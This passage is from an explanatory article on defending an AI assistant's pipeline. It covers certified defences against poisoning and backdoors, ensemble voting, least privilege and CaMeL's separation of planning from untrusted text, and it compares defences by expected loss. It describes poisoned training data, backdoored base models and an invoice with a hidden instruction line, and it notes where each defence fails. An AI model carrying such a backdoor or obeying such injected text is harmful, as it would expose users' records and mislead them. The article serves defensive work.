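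Tighter methods exist, but they are even harder to scale. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) works out the possible results of each training step exactly, which lets the ranges shrink again. On the toy problem, with changes of up to 0.01 to the training data, this raised certified accuracy from 71.5% to 81.4%. This version covers only training data, and most tests used two-layer networks on small tables of data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) treats all of training as one exact calculation. It was tested on single-layer models with at most 320 training examples. On a problem with 100 examples, it could prove the worst case within an hour only if the attacker changed five labels or fewer.

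Another approach is to train many models and combine their predictions by voting. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a small random sample of the training data, with random noise added. If 2% of the data is poisoned and each sample has 50 examples, about 36% of the models are trained without any poisoned examples (0.98⁵⁰). The noise weakens the effect of poisoned examples in the other samples, and noise added to the input weakens the effect of the trigger.

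Suppose s poisoned examples reach a model, each altered by a distance of at most ε_f, while the trigger alters the input by at most ε_te. With σ as the strength of the noise, the part of the guarantee that depends on the noise is governed by

r = √(s × ε_f² + ε_te²) / σ

A smaller r gives a stronger guarantee. Adding more noise reduces r, but it also makes each model perform worse. If the two limits are equal, the trigger counts as one more poisoned example, so a single calculation covers both stages.

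Rose and Oprea combined sampling with added noise and certified over 45% of test answers on handwritten ones and sevens with 2% of the training images poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could certify essentially nothing beyond 0.5%. The new guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence and required 10,000 models. They also assume a limit on how much the attacker can alter each image. On all ten digits, when that limit was doubled from 1 to 2, the noise contributed almost nothing beyond what sampling already guaranteed.

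Voting also works on language models, though not yet as a joint guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools into 500 groups, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a model with a billion weights on each. They assume the worst, that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of one copy's vote. If V₁ copies favour the winning answer and V₂ the runner-up, the answer is safe from k poisoned examples whenever

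V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The factor of two arises because a stolen vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which changes both totals. Ghitu and Wicker also calculated how many examples an attacker would need to make the assistant choose a particular wrong tool. In the median test case, the number was at least 249, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 votes.

The copies together picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A comparison with a single model trained on all 50,000 examples would better show how much the splitting reduces accuracy. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, though enough processors working in parallel would remove the delay.

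Voting can also do better in practice than its worst-case guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences and compared a single model with a vote among 20 models. In the case where the attack worked best, voting reduced its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

If the accounting company has 5,000 fine-tuning samples and puts 100 in each group, it gets 50 copies and a guarantee against at most 24 poisoned samples. That may be enough to stop somebody who gets a few forum threads into the data, but not an agency that writes all the sample answers. The copies can also all fail together, because they start from the same downloaded model. If that model has a backdoor, the attacker may control every vote without poisoning any samples. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates don't cover that attack or changes to the prompt.

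*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining voting across models with limits on how far poisoning can move each model's weights. This might be less pessimistic than assuming that one bad example controls a model's whole vote. For now, the joint certificates cover only models far smaller than the company's assistant, and the certificates for language models leave out half of a backdoor attack.

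### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The expected loss from an attack is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the damage it does. Filters and tests reduce the chance of success, while other measures reduce the damage even when nobody notices the attack.

The oldest of these defences is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its job requires. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same hostile text can be harmless to a chatbot in a sealed environment but dangerous to an assistant that can write to a database. Suppose the accounting company's database releases only the signed-in customer's records. A clever question, a poisoned forum thread and a tampered compiler might each make the assistant request somebody else's records, but the database would reject all three requests, whether or not the company's two classifiers would have missed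 the same attacks.

The database has to enforce the restriction, because an instruction not to look at other accounts would be useless once an attacker controlled the assistant. The restriction also makes the assistant less useful, for example to a bookkeeper who manages accounts for twelve clients. The company could grant that bookkeeper access to all twelve, but an attack during the bookkeeper's session could then reach all twelve.

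CaMeL, a 2025 design, applies the same idea to prompt injection, in which a model mistakes instructions in text from an outside source for its user's. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL as a combination of two older ideas. One is the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to separate the model that plans and acts from the model that reads untrusted text. The other, from conventional security, is to track where each piece of information came from and who may see it.

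Suppose a customer asks the assistant to read an uploaded invoice and send the total to their bookkeeper. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. A planning model sees the customer's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that reads the invoice, extracts the total, finds the bookkeeper's address and sends the message.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program.
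3. When the program needs something from the invoice, a second model reads it and returns the value. This model has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before it uses a tool, it checks the labels against the company's rules.

A hidden line in the invoice asking for the customer's bank details cannot add a step, since the program already exists and the planning model never sees the line. Separating the models isn't enough, though, because if the program takes the bookkeeper's address from the invoice, an attacker could put a different address there. The labels would show that the address came from an untrusted document, and a suitable rule would stop the message.

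*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of tests for AI agents, with little change in the number of tasks completed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also rates the trade-off highly, but predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, which implies that some loss remains. The loss is probably greatest for requests such as "do whatever this letter asks", because the planning model would have to see the letter to know what to do.

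CaMeL does not stop several attacks on the pipeline. It treats the planning model as trusted, so a backdoor in that model's weights could make it write a harmful program in response to an innocent request, though the interpreter's rules would still limit what the program could do. A malicious package like the altered LiteLLM can read passwords from the machine without using any of the assistant's tools. CaMeL also doesn't prevent theft of the weights, or stop the invoice's author from getting the second model to return a false total.

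Restrictions have to suit the place where the information is kept. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that training a model not to memorise records doesn't help if it can retrieve documents it shouldn't see, and that restricting retrieval doesn't protect a password written into the system prompt. They recommend treating the system prompt as something users may eventually read.

### What general guidance offers

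Published frameworks are more useful for finding possible defences than for choosing between them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that two of the best known, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and the security non-profit OWASP's top-ten list of risks for language models, provide a shared vocabulary and categories of countermeasures. They argue that developers still need to know where in the system an attack arises, which trust boundary failed, what the model had permission to do, and how to combine defences.

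Their own survey answers the first three questions better than the fourth. It matches defences to each stage of the pipeline and each kind of attacker, and sorts them into five broad groups: fixed technical controls, more robust models, monitoring and attack exercises, privacy measures, and governance. The accounting company could use the survey to see that it has four controls on its chat window and none on its fine-tuning data. But the survey presents its table of stages as a checklist, without the costs or success rates needed to rank the links. It also lists how to combine defences against prompt injection as an open problem.

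A company therefore has to supply its own figures. For instance, it can use attestation to find out which supplier produced a file, but not to decide whether checking that file is a better use of money than restricting the database.

### Choosing between a stronger link and another layer

Suppose the accounting company can afford one measure this year. It could filter forum threads more strictly, which would make the easiest attack harder. Or it could add a second check on its software dependencies, which are harder to attack and already have one check.

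If the company faces a single attacker who can use any route to the same goal, its security depends on the easiest route. A second check on dependencies would not hinder an attacker who can plant a backdoor more easily through the data. Stricter data filtering would make the attack harder, but only until a dependency became the easiest route.

More often, different people attack different routes for different reasons. The company can then estimate the yearly loss from each route:

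expected loss = attempts per year × chance of success × damage

The figures below are invented. They assume that a poisoned thread makes the assistant give bad advice, while a malicious package steals customer records.

| | Forum threads | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success now | 40% | 50% |
| Damage if successful | 20 | 400 |
| Expected loss per year | 4 | 20 |

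If stricter filtering of forum threads cuts an attack's chance of success from 40% to 10%, it saves 0.5 × 0.3 × 20 = 3 a year. If a second check on dependencies catches 60% of the attacks that get past the first, an attack's chance of success there falls from 50% to 20%, which saves 0.1 × 0.3 × 400 = 12 a year. If both cost the same, the second check is the better choice, even though forum threads are easier to attack and attackers try them five times as often.

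The result depends heavily on how much the two dependency checks overlap. If the second catches a share c of what the first misses, it saves 0.1 × 0.5 × c × 400 = 20c, which equals the 3 saved by filtering when c is 15%. If both checks use the same list of known malicious packages, c could easily be below 15%, in which case the company should choose the filter. It can estimate c by running the second check on examples the first missed.

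The number of attempts is harder to estimate, but a rough idea may be enough. With c at 60%, filtering is better only if attackers try forum threads more than 20 times as often as dependencies. The company can judge whether the ratio is closer to 5 or to 50 without knowing either number exactly.

The company should also consider what blocked attackers will do next. Each attempt on the dependencies costs the company 0.5 × 400 = 200 on average. If stricter filtering leads just 3% of the forum attackers to try the dependencies instead, that adds 0.5 × 0.03 × 200 = 3 a year and cancels the whole saving. This matters less if most forum attackers only want to make the assistant talk nonsense and have no use for customer records.

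Limiting the damage may be better than either measure. If moving most customer records out of reach of the machine that runs the assistant reduces the damage from a malicious package from 400 to 100, the company saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 15 a year. To calculate this, the company needs to know which records the machine can reach, but not c.
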